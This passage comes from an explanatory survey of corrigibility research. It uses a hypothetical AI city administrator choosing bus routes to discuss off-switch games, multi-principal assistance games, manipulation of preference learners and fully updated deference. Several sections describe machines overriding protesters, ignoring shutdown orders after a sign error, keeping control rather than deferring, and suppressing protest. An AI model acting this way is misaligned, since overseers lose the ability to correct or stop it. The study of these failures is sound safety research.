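Suppose the error rate stays at 2%, but the machine assigns a 1-in-1,000 chance to its plan doing 1,000 units of harm. Acting at once is now worth 38.96 units and deferring is worth 39.62, so the machine defers. This supports the argument that objections should carry weight when a catastrophe is possible. It also supports Neth, because a tiny change in the possibilities the machine considers determines whether anyone can stop it.

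Garber and colleagues give another reason to worry about a machine that overrides people for their own good. The payoff in such models may not capture everything people care about, so maximising it may still leave them worse off. For example, residents may want a say in how the city runs, which a payoff that counts only journeys would leave out.

An override matters less when people can undo the decision. If the new bus routes turn out badly, residents can protest again and the administrator can bring back the old ones. Neth borrows Russell's example of an irreversible decision, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough in the plan and slightly doubtful about people's answers would go ahead without asking.

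## Models of one machine serving people who disagree

Unlike the off-switch game, which has only one person, a city has many principals, the people whose preferences the machine is meant to serve. Protesters are only some of them, and stopping a plan may help the protesters but harm everyone else.

### Ninety who gain and ten who lose

A hypothetical town of 100 residents is considering new bus routes. Ninety residents would gain 1 unit each from slightly faster journeys. Ten would lose 15 units each, because the new routes would no longer stop at the hospital where they have treatment. The total is 90 × 1 − 10 × 15 = −60, so a machine that maximises the total should drop the plan, even though a vote would pass it by 90 to 10.

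Theorem 1 doesn't help here, even if everyone is perfectly rational. If one of the ninety holds the off switch, the plan goes ahead and the town loses 60 units. If one of the ten holds it, the plan stops, but the same person would also stop a plan that gave the ninety 2 units each, even though the town as a whole would gain 30 units.

So the machine can't treat a march by the ten as a veto, and it may not learn much from the march either. It could already see from the route map that ten people would lose their stop, but it doesn't know how much that matters to them. They might march even if they would lose only 4 units each, in which case the total would be +50.

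The march matters only if it reveals preference intensity, meaning how much people care rather than which side they are on. Suppose that each person who marches loses 5 units, in wages and a Saturday spent in the rain, and that the machine drops the plan only if all ten march. People who would lose 4 units from the plan stay at home, and people who would lose 15 march, so the machine can tell the two cases apart. Dropping the plan saves the town 60 units, and the marchers lose 50 by marching.

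That margin is thin, and it depends on the machine knowing that the loss is either 4 or 15. If the loss could be anything, a march would prove that the total is negative only if it burdened each of the ten by at least 9 units. They would then give up at least 90 units to save the town 60, so marching would do more harm than the plan.

### What a vote leaves out

If residents always vote for what suits them, a vote shows which side each is on but not how much is at stake for them. Votes reveal more when residents make mistakes, because they make more of them when less is at stake. Under the noisy-rationality formula with β at 10, each of the ninety approves the plan about 52% of the time, because so little is at stake for them, and each of the ten approves it about 18% of the time. The expected total is 49 votes out of 100, so the plan narrowly fails, which is the right result. With β at 1,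 residents make fewer errors and the expected total rises to 66 votes, enough to pass.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive a general limit from this effect. They study language models trained on many people's choices between pairs of answers. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least half the precision of people's choices, where precision is the inverse of β. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the precision is 10, people pick an option that is better by 0.2 about 88% of the time. For some populations, any method will then deliver no more than about a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

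In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences. The time people take to answer also gives some information about how strongly they feel. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeats a machine needs to rank options by average utility.

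An AI administrator could use this approach without a protest. It might ask each resident whether a commute that was five minutes shorter would make up for losing the hospital stop, and then ask about ten minutes and twenty. But residents who knew how their answers would be used would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Assistance games with many principals

Most work on assistance games avoids this problem by modeling only one person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the games up to much more complex goals but still defines them as one human and one assistant with a shared reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also gives the human and the assistant the same reward.

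Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the model to N people. Person i has a private reward function Rᵢ and gives the machine one demonstration, a sequence of actions that it can watch. The machine infers what it can from all the demonstrations and then acts. Its goal is to maximise a social welfare function, a rule that combines many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues use the sum:

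Machine: choose the action a that maximises R₁(a) + R₂(a) + … + R_N(a)

Person i: choose the demonstration that leads the machine to the action with the highest Rᵢ

These two goals are the same when the machine serves one person, but they can conflict when it serves two or more, and a person may then do better by misleading the machine.

The problem is harder with several people than with one, even if everyone is honest. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a machine that watches people choose among several options and then commits to one. It ends up with the best option if it serves one person who never errs, but if it serves several people, it may settle on a worse one and keep losing value for as long as it acts. Suppose one resident values three routes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each rides their favourite,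 so the machine never sees anyone choose the middle route, even though it has the highest total value, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for each of the others.

### Gibbard's theorem

A decision rule is called straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that, when people's preferences can vary widely enough, every straightforward rule is a lottery over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose. Fickinger and colleagues use this result to show that any machine that learns from demonstrations, takes several people into account and can choose among three or more actions will sometimes give someone a reason to act strategically.

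The theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no vote on a single bus plan, because the vote has only two outcomes and nobody gains by voting against their own interest. But such a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) notes that when a decision has two options and people cannot use money to show how much they care, efficient rules reduce to votes for or against. The town would then vote honestly and still adopt a plan that loses it 60 units.

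*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of this type for AI systems. One of them picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody can gain by lying to it, but in the town it would build the routes 90% of the time, for an expected value of −54. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far such a lottery can fall short of the best total. The shortfall is largest when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposing one, as in the town.

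They also show that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models on people's choices, can be equivalent on average to answering each question as a randomly chosen rater would. This worst case did not arise in their four sets of real choices, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, so the loss was limited. Removing a hospital stop to speed up everyone else's commute seems closer to the worst case than most of those choices do.

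### How one demonstrator can bias the machine

Fickinger and colleagues show that one widely used family of methods can be manipulated in practice, not just in principle, because working out how to do it is feasible. These methods pool all the demonstrations and look for the single reward function that best explains them. The best fit is the one under which the machine's behaviour would match the average behaviour in the demonstrations.

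Suppose the machine records five residents' hospital trips for a month and designs a network around the average. Four of them make 2 trips each. The fifth also needs only 2 but wants a network designed for 4, and so makes 5 × 4 − 4 × 2 = 12 trips to raise the average to 4. In general, the manipulator multiplies the desired average by the number of residents and subtracts everyone else's total.

Real demonstrations have many features, and the environment limits what anyone can do, so the manipulator must find the possible demonstration closest to this target. Fickinger and colleagues turn the search into a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem (Proposition 1). In a small simulated grid, their program found the best demonstration very quickly. They compare such exaggeration to the extreme messages that users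 sent Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for AI systems trained on people's comparisons. In the worst case, one rater who lies strategically can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that removes all reason to lie can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of raters.

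Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and then takes a median, which one person can't move far by exaggerating. Under further assumptions, this removes most of the incentive to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and answers grow. In the town, however, the median resident gains 1 unit, while residents lose 0.6 on average. A machine that used the median would build the routes whether or not the ten exaggerated, because the median gives very little weight to how strongly people feel, even when they report it truthfully.

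### Making lies expensive

Fickinger and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call a collegial mechanism. The machine learns from actions that matter to people for their own sake. Each person then cares about two things:

w × Rᵢ(own demonstration) + Rᵢ(what the machine does afterwards)

The weight w is the importance of the demonstration relative to the machine's later action. Fickinger and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the error rate. If w is zero, the demonstration is just a message, and a resident loses nothing by lying. If w is large, a resident who lies by making ten needless trips to the hospital wastes a lot of time.

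According to Proposition 2, if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M and w is greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward. In the simplest case, the demonstration is a single choice. A false choice gives up at least 1 unit of reward, which is a loss of at least w after weighting. Changing the machine's action can gain a person at most M, which is less than w, so they can't benefit from lying.

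Proposition 4 concerns three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's values for the three options add up to 1. The share of all possible sets of values that would give a voter a reason to vote strategically in some situation is one third when w is 0 and one ninth when w is 1.

Suppose a voter values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two votes go to the second and third options. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. A vote for the second option makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the voter lies. If voting for an option also means living with it for a while, with w at 1, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a lie is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the voter votes honestly. A voter with values of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02 would still lie, because the second option is almost as good as the first.

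### Is a march this kind of act?

A march burdens honest and dishonest participants alike, whereas in a collegial mechanism, honest people enjoy demonstrating their preferences and only liars lose by it. A resident who would lose 15 units and one who would lose 6 but pretends to lose 15 both give up a Saturday to march.

A march can show that the plan matters more to people than the burden of marching, but that burden varies a lot. Suppose ten hospital patients would each lose 15 units under the plan, but marching would burden each of them by 20, because they are ill or would lose a shift. Ten students would each lose 2 units, and marching would burden each of them by 1. Only the students march, although the patients would lose more. Fickinger and colleagues raise a related objection to voting schemes in which people pay to express stronger preferences, since utility is hard to infer from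 willingness to pay when voters have unequal wealth. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann's signalling model deals with another group, extremists who would protest whatever the policy.

The weight w is also likely to be small for protest. Fickinger and colleagues point out in their earlier paper that the demonstration counts for less the more often the machine acts afterwards. A march takes a day, while the bus network it concerns may last twenty years. In the grid simulation, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when w was above about 100. An administrator with lasting power over a town would make w smaller, so the signals it received would be least honest when its decisions were hardest to reverse.

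Some forms of protest fit the remedy better. A resident who boycotts the new buses has to walk or drive, and one who secretly likes them gives up something by staying off, so a boycott is closer than a march to an honest demonstration. However, a boycott can start only after the routes have changed, and the machine could detect it from ticket sales without permitting any public protest.

### Which total?

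So far, the machine has tried to maximise a sum. Other social welfare functions treat the same losses differently. Suppose every resident starts with 20 units of welfare and the ten would lose 15 under each of three plans, while the gain to each of the ninety varies:

| Rule | Ninety gain 1 each | Ninety gain 2 each | Ninety gain 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Build | Build | Build |
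| Sum of welfare | Drop | Build | Build |
| Product of welfare | Drop | Drop | Build |
| Welfare of the worst-off | Drop | Drop | Drop |

Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is higher when the same total is shared more equally. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option gives everybody 2 units, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the product is higher for the first option.

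Perfect information about everyone's preferences would not determine which row of the table the machine should use. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) models an AI agent acting for several principals who discount the future at different rates. The paper uses the sum and points out that the sum can include weights for people with higher priority. Somebody still has to choose those weights. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) says that even a machine devoted to human well-being will certainly have a welfare function that differs from some people's.

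Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximising the sum subject to a floor below which nobody may fall. This is the same as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise end up below the floor. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Without a floor, all three methods they tried left some people worse off than random answers would have. A floor limited this harm but lowered the average.

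A floor would also change what protesters have to prove. If no resident may lose more than 10 units, one hospital patient can block the plan by showing a loss of 15, however much the ninety gain. This makes a true complaint easier to act on, but it also gives every opponent of a plan a reason to claim a loss of more than 10 units, even if their real loss is smaller.

If designers don't choose a welfare function, the machine may still apply one. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models allocate tasks to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. They describe most of the 20 as strongly utilitarian. All 20 shared out the work less equally than random assignment, scoring between 0.42 and 0.64 for equality, while random assignment scored 0.82. But none reached even 60% of the efficiency of a simple rule that favoured the best performers,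 so "utilitarian" may be too strong a label. Threats or temptations in the prompt made the allocations fairer. A governing AI that could be swayed in this way might respond to an angry crowd by changing how it weighs people against each other, even if it had learned nothing new about what they stood to lose.

### Keeping the welfare function uncertain

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a machine making high-stakes decisions should not settle on one welfare function at all. The argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that sound hard to reject:

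- Making everyone in a population happier and adding more people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- If a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, an equal population of the same size, at a level slightly above that of the badly off, is at least as good.
- If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the happier one is better.
- Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

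The first two principles imply that some vast population of lives barely worth living is at least as good as the very happy population. By the third, a slightly happier version of the vast population is strictly better than the very happy one. The fourth principle rules this out, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four.

Eckersley derives a minimum amount of uncertainty from this impossibility. Whatever the correct ranking is, it must violate at least one of the four principles. The machine's probabilities that each is violated must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n + 1 principles, at least one must be 1/(n + 1) or more. Learning from people doesn't avoid this, because people's choices between pairs of outcomes contain the same conflict.

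A bus plan is unlikely to raise questions about who will exist, though a fifty-year housing plan might. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among goals such as freedom, fairness and well-being, but the theorems about those conflicts are less developed.

This kind of uncertainty doesn't by itself give the machine a reason to listen, since it could average the candidate welfare functions. Eckersley suggests that the machine instead act only if one option leads by a set margin of probability, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 50 percentage points, it would ask if one option led by 70% to 30%.

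It is less clear whom the machine should ask, because the ten and the ninety would each have an interest in the answer. A march can show how much the ten would lose, but not whether gains to others can justify that loss. Protesters do argue about this, for instance by saying that nobody should be cut off from a hospital, and the machine would have to treat such arguments as evidence about the welfare function.

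Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Both conjectures rest mainly on an analogy with human politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. Neth's machine fits the second conjecture poorly, because it was uncertain what people wanted and would still have done better to ban a march that blocked traffic and could not change the machine's decision.

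## Results on inferring preferences, and how protest can be explained away

Whether a march can change an AI administrator's decision depends partly on what the administrator believes about the people marching. In the first bus example, the machine expected a large protest against 60% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones, so a protest raised its estimate of the chance of harm from 30% to 72%. Suppose a second machine has the same plan, the same starting estimate and the same crowd outside. It differs only in believing that people would protest against a harmless plan 50% of the time, because they are misinformed or dislike change:

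P(harm given protest) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.18 / 0.53 = 0.34

Its estimate rises only from 30% to 34%. With 10 units at stake either way, going ahead is still worth about 3.2 units, so it builds the routes. Five such protests would raise the estimate above 50% if they were independent, but a machine that attributes them to a shared rumour would not treat them as independent. Yet this machine has the same goal as the first and follows Bayes' rule just as well.

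The second machine could try to check its opinion of residents by counting protests. Its model predicts that 53% of its plans will draw a large protest. If 53% do, that is equally consistent with 30% of its plans being harmful and the public marching against half of the harmless ones, or with 86% being harmful and the public marching against only 10% of the harmless ones. The machine therefore can't tell from the count alone whether residents often protest harmless plans or most of its plans are harmful.

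### One resident, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. Together, these produce the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every possible situation.

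The machine in their proof already knows the person's whole policy, so watching the person for longer would give it no new information. Even so, any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

Take a resident who marches against a plan to remove the hospital stop. The obvious explanation is that the resident wants to keep the stop and is fairly sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three others, which they call degenerate, that fit the behaviour just as well:

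- The resident wants nothing, and marching is part of a fixed routine.
- The resident wants only to do whatever the resident in fact does, and succeeds every time.
- The resident wants to avoid doing whatever the resident in fact does, and fails every time.

A fourth alternative reverses both halves of the obvious explanation. The resident wants the stop removed, but reliably acts against that wish.

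When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines produce any of the three degenerate explanations, so they are close to the shortest possible. The obvious explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

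The claim that the obvious explanation is more complex is a conjecture, and the argument for it is weaker than the rest. Motives can be complicated and still belong to the shortest account of what people do, because they help produce the behaviour. But this objection doesn't apply to the reversed explanation, which adds little more than two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't separate it from the original. An administrator relying on simplicity alone therefore couldn't tell whether to save the hospital stop or remove it.

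### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Because people often agree when they judge each other's motives, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One such assumption might be that adults who spend a Saturday marching about bus service usually know which bus they need.

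The second bus machine also relies on a normative assumption, because it counts dislike of change as a reason to discount a protest. But a resident with poor eyesight who has memorised the timetable loses something real when the timetable changes. The machine cannot learn from any number of marches whether to treat this dislike as a bias or as a preference.

Researchers disagree about how many normative assumptions a machine needs. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the machine can then make sense of psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about motives. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that each label helps only with similar cases. Language models can now discuss motives and biases fluently, which gives some support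 to the optimistic scenario. But protests are likely to involve cases where people disagree about what to label a bias and what to label a preference.

The theorem also covers what marchers say they want, because speech is behaviour. A machine could take a placard about the hospital bus as a sincere request, a bargaining position or a slogan copied from a neighbour. Once the machine assumes that people are mostly honest, which is a fairly modest assumption, it can learn far more from their answers than from a head count.

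Other evidence can reduce the number of assumptions needed to infer preferences. Commenting on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Preferences should affect both, but some biases affect only one. If residents march against a plan but approve of it in a survey a month later, a bias has probably affected one of the responses, though the mismatch doesn't show which.

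Knowing the reasoning behind an action can also help to identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action through different reasoning. For a protest, the minutes of a residents' meeting might show whether people had seen the correct route map before they decided to march.

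### Getting the noise wrong

Noisy rationality is a normative assumption. Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula for it separately, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economic version, choices look random because the person knows things the analyst can't see. Some machine-learning methods instead treat the randomness as a failure to choose the best option. So when residents reject a plan that looks good, the formula can describe their choice whether they are confused or know that the connecting bus is always full.

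The usual formula also treats people's mistakes as independent. Suppose 20 residents, each right 60% of the time, all call the bus plan harmful. If they judged it independently, the chance of harm rises from 30% to more than 99.9%. If they all repeated one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, it rises to 39%. A machine with the wrong model of people can therefore infer far too much from a protest, as well as too little.

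Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when the error rate, set by beta, is wrong. In their model, a person gives orders to a machine that has the features of each option but must learn how much weight the person puts on each feature. They compared an optimal learner, which combines the orders with its prior beliefs about the weights, and a maximum-likelihood learner. The latter ignores prior beliefs and picks the weights that make the orders most probable.

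A wrong beta can change what the optimal learner does, but not what the maximum-likelihood learner does. Suppose a bus plan is worth either 10 or −10 units, with a 30% chance of −10, and a resident says "no". If the optimal learner sets beta at 10, its estimate of the chance of harm rises to 54% and it drops the plan. If it sets beta at 20, which means noisier answers, its estimate rises to only 41% and it goes ahead. The maximum-likelihood learner drops the plan in both cases, because a higher beta makes a "no" weaker evidence of harm but never evidence of benefit.

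This makes the maximum-likelihood learner look like the safer choice for an administrator. Milli and colleagues also show that it is at least as likely to obey a person's first order as any other learner of this type. But it ignores whatever it already knew, and it is robust only to mistakes about how noisy protest is. In the example that opened this section, it would drop the plan after a protest, because 60% is more than 50%. But if it believed that harmless plans drew protests 65% of the time, it would take a protest as a sign that the plan was good.

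Better models of people will reduce such errors but not eliminate them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely free of misspecification, which occurs when a model excludes the truth or gives it the wrong weight. Designers therefore need to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred preferences.

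### Concerns missing from the model

Suppose the machine's model of residents accounts for journey times and fares but not for direct access to the hospital. A resident who keeps rejecting networks that are both faster and cheaper will then look irrational, however the machine weighs time against money.

Milli and colleagues simulated gaps like this with a maximum-likelihood learner that chose among ten options. When it lacked features that the person cared about, it obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a machine that followed every order. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the best possible result. An administrator whose model included the colour of the buses might at first give way because it inferred that residents disliked the colour, but later objections would correct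 this. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

Even a model with the right features can rule out a reasonable demand. Milli and colleagues give an abstract example that can be applied to buses. An AI administrator can increase both the frequency and the coverage of services, reduce both by the same amounts, or leave them alone. If it values a network by a weighted sum of the two features, one of the changes always scores at least as well as leaving things alone. No set of weights makes leaving things alone the single best option, so the administrator will never do it, even if a crowd demands it.

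They also propose a test for missing features, which starts with a trial period in which the machine obeys every order. For each order, the machine works out the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to the same action. With a complete set of features, they nearly always would. If the weights fail this check too often, the machine concludes that its model is missing something and continues to obey. In simulations with ten trial orders, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

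An AI administrator could have a similar trial period. It would give way to every large protest and record whether anything in its model could explain the protest without assuming the protesters were mistaken. If too many protests remained unexplained, it would keep giving way. But a city might take years to produce ten large protests. A crowd may also only reject a plan, and almost any set of weights can explain a single rejection. The test would reveal more if the administrator published several alternatives and protesters said which one they wanted.

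### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a machine whose objective may contain a mistake. It can take a safe action worth 1 unit or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. The machine's programming is correct in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

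The faulty machine is still unsure what the person wants, but the risky action is better under both possibilities it considers. If the person orders the safe action, the machine treats the order as a random slip, which it expects in fewer than 1% of cases, and takes the risky action anyway. The person loses 50 units in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 units. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 units, the person would be better off without the machine. Adding an order to shut down doesn't help, because the machine has no more reason to follow it than the order to take the safe action.

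The same thing could happen to an administrator whose software counted hospital journeys as a burden to reduce. It might be very unsure how much weight to give those journeys, but it would try to cut them under every weight it considered possible. Its uncertainty about its objective was supposed to make it listen, but all the objectives it considered would be wrong.

In Carey's game, hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order raises the expected result to 0.9 units. But the faulty machine avoids the situation in which the order applies if it can. A large enough reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed machine shut down. Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, which would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. A law that cancelled any route change with 20,000 objections would have a similar advantage, because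 it wouldn't depend on the machine's assessment of the objectors.

Carey also describes an error that the test for missing features would not catch. Suppose the administrator's model puts direct buses to the hospital and journeys with a change in one category, "hospital service". Residents keep asking for a direct bus, and the model correctly predicts each request as "hospital service". So the machine passes the test, ends the trial period and provides the journey with a change.

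Carey chose the probabilities and losses to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often real systems would contain such errors. But the example requires only one wrong sign, and large software projects contain many mistakes that small.

### Watching people and testing them

Researchers have recently studied what a machine can learn by watching people who have a bias or are still finding out what they like. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) proves that some biases cannot be detected from a person's choices. For example, a resident might try several bus routes and gradually settle on the one that seems most punctual, but notice only half of the on-time arrivals. A route that is on time 80% of the time would then seem to be on time 40% of the time, and the resident would behave exactly like an accurate observer whose bus is on time 40% of the time. In simulations,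 programs that tried to tell the two apart from up to 800 choices were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

An observer who also sees the real outcomes can tell them apart. An administrator with bus arrival records would therefore be better placed than the observer in the theorem, provided that the records measured what residents cared about. Arrival times alone would not show, for example, that a bus was on time but too full to board.

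Testing can reveal some biases that watching may miss. People with confirmation bias discount evidence against what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect a strong form of it by making a person's preferred option fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would have given up. The test can't reveal anything about a bias that doesn't depend on what the person believes. About 16 forced failures were enough in their simulations, but they consider even that far too disruptive for real use and say that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. If an administrator sabotaged a bus route to test its passengers for bias, people would have good reason to protest.

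A more honest way to test for a false belief is to correct it and see whether the protest shrinks. If residents think the plan removes the hospital stop when it only moves the stop 50 metres, the administrator can publish the map. If the protest then shrinks, the belief was probably the cause. Otherwise, residents may dislike the move itself or distrust the map.

Residents also need time to find out how new bus routes suit them, which makes their preferences harder to infer. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people whose choices improve with experience. If the machine assumes only this improvement, it can learn which option people like best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much they value each option. It can recover those values if it also assumes that people become noisily rational with a known error rate.

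In the town where ninety residents gain slightly and ten lose heavily, the machine must therefore assume something about how people make mistakes to infer from the ten's choices how strongly they feel. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work showing that irrationality can even help a machine infer preferences if the machine models it correctly. With the wrong model, the machine would misjudge how much people care.

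### When the protesters are wrong

Some protests rest on false beliefs, and a machine that could never discount them would serve people badly. Suppose the second machine is right that the public marches against half of all harmless plans. A machine that always gives way then averages 2.3 units per plan, compared with 4 for a machine that ignores protest. That loss of 1.7 units is larger than the 1.1 units a machine loses by wrongly dismissing a well-informed public. Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. If a harmful plan did 20 units of harm instead of 10, a 34% chance of harm would be just enough to make the second machine drop it.

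Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out a danger in the case for disobedience. A machine that best served people's preferences, they write, "would take control away from an irrational human". By its own calculation, it would gain from changing how people behave as well as from ignoring them. Their model does not include self-determination as a reason against this, so an AI administrator could campaign to stop residents marching and record the campaign as a benefit to them.

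A machine that overrides protests can still discover that it has misjudged the public by seeing how the plans turn out. If it expected 34% of the plans that drew protests to prove harmful and 72% did, it should trust protests more. A machine that always gives way never sees this evidence, because it drops those plans. Trying a plan in one district for a few months could provide some of the same evidence with less harm. But the machine would still have to measure the harm that people were protesting about. If its model left out hospital access, it would judge the trial a success because journeys were faster and fares were lower.

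## Arguments about an objective that is learned or fixed

An administrator that is unsure what residents want has a reason to permit protest, because a march may improve its decision. It would lose this reason if it learned so much about residents that a march could no longer change its decision, or if a legislature gave it an objective that evidence about residents' wishes could not alter.

### Learning until protest stops mattering

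Protest can stop changing the machine's decisions long before the machine is certain. In the original bus example, a large protest raised the machine's estimate of harm from 30% to 72%, so it dropped the plan. Suppose years of ticket records and complaints have made it a better planner, and its estimate for a new plan starts at 10%. A large protest now raises the estimate only to 40%, and the machine builds the routes anyway.

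When the stakes are equal either way, a protest can change the decision only if the machine's initial estimate is between about 14% and 69%. Below this range the machine builds even if people march, and above it the machine drops the plan even if nobody does. In either case the march has no information value, so the machine loses its reason to permit it.

Milli and colleagues prove that a machine that learns well ends up in a similar position. They define a machine's obedience as the probability that it follows a person's order. If the machine's estimate of what the person wants converges on the truth, its obedience converges on the probability that the person's order was the best option (Theorem 2). In simulations with ten options, obedience fell until the machine followed only optimal orders.

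Suppose a resident picks the better of two plans 73% of the time. A fully trained machine would always pick the better plan, so it would do what the resident asks in 73% of cases. It would make the same choices without hearing from the resident, though an observer might call it responsive. Milli and colleagues also find that a machine learns more slowly from people who make more mistakes, but eventually gains more by overriding them.

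None of this harms residents if the machine has learned correctly, because it then overrides them only when they are mistaken. The model also assumes that preferences never change. If the public changed its mind, the machine would have more to learn.

### Fully updated deference

A machine may also resist correction now because it expects to learn later. This is part of the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an encyclopaedia-style article, presents the argument made by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its example is a machine with three possible objectives, though the example could equally be about buses.

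Suppose an administrator thinks that residents mainly want fast journeys, direct buses to the hospital or low fares, and gives each a probability of one third. It starts building for speed, and residents march to demand that it give up control of the buses. It infers that speed was the wrong goal, which leaves the other two with a probability of one half each. A network built for the right goal would be worth 100 units, one built for the wrong goal nothing, and a compromise 40 under either goal. A network run by the residents would be worth 60, because they know what they want but are worse at planning than the administrator.

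| What the machine does next | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build for hospital access, or build for low fares | 50 |
| Build the compromise | 40 |
| Give up control to residents | 60 |
| Keep control, find out which goal is right, then build for it | 90 |

The last figure assumes that the time spent finding out loses 10 units. If the machine cannot find out, it gives up control even though it estimates that it is the better planner, which is the result that advocates of uncertainty want. If it can find out, it keeps control unless finding out would lose more than 40 units.

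Arbital explains why designers can't remove the last option by making the machine believe that it can't discover which goal is right. The machine was willing to give up control only because it believed that residents' choices would follow the true goal. If they do, the machine can learn the goal by watching them. If nothing could ever show which goal is right, the machine would go back to acting on a fixed average of the goals.

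Learning also can't repair a mistake in what the machine is trying to learn. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a machine whose designers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and could treat a protest as evidence about which to use, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

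### Whether the right objective is on the list

The administrator's refusal to give up control may be good for residents. If they want hospital access or low fares, they get 90 units instead of 60. A defender of uncertainty can therefore argue that deference isn't the real problem, because the machine does harm only if the true objective is missing from its list of candidates.

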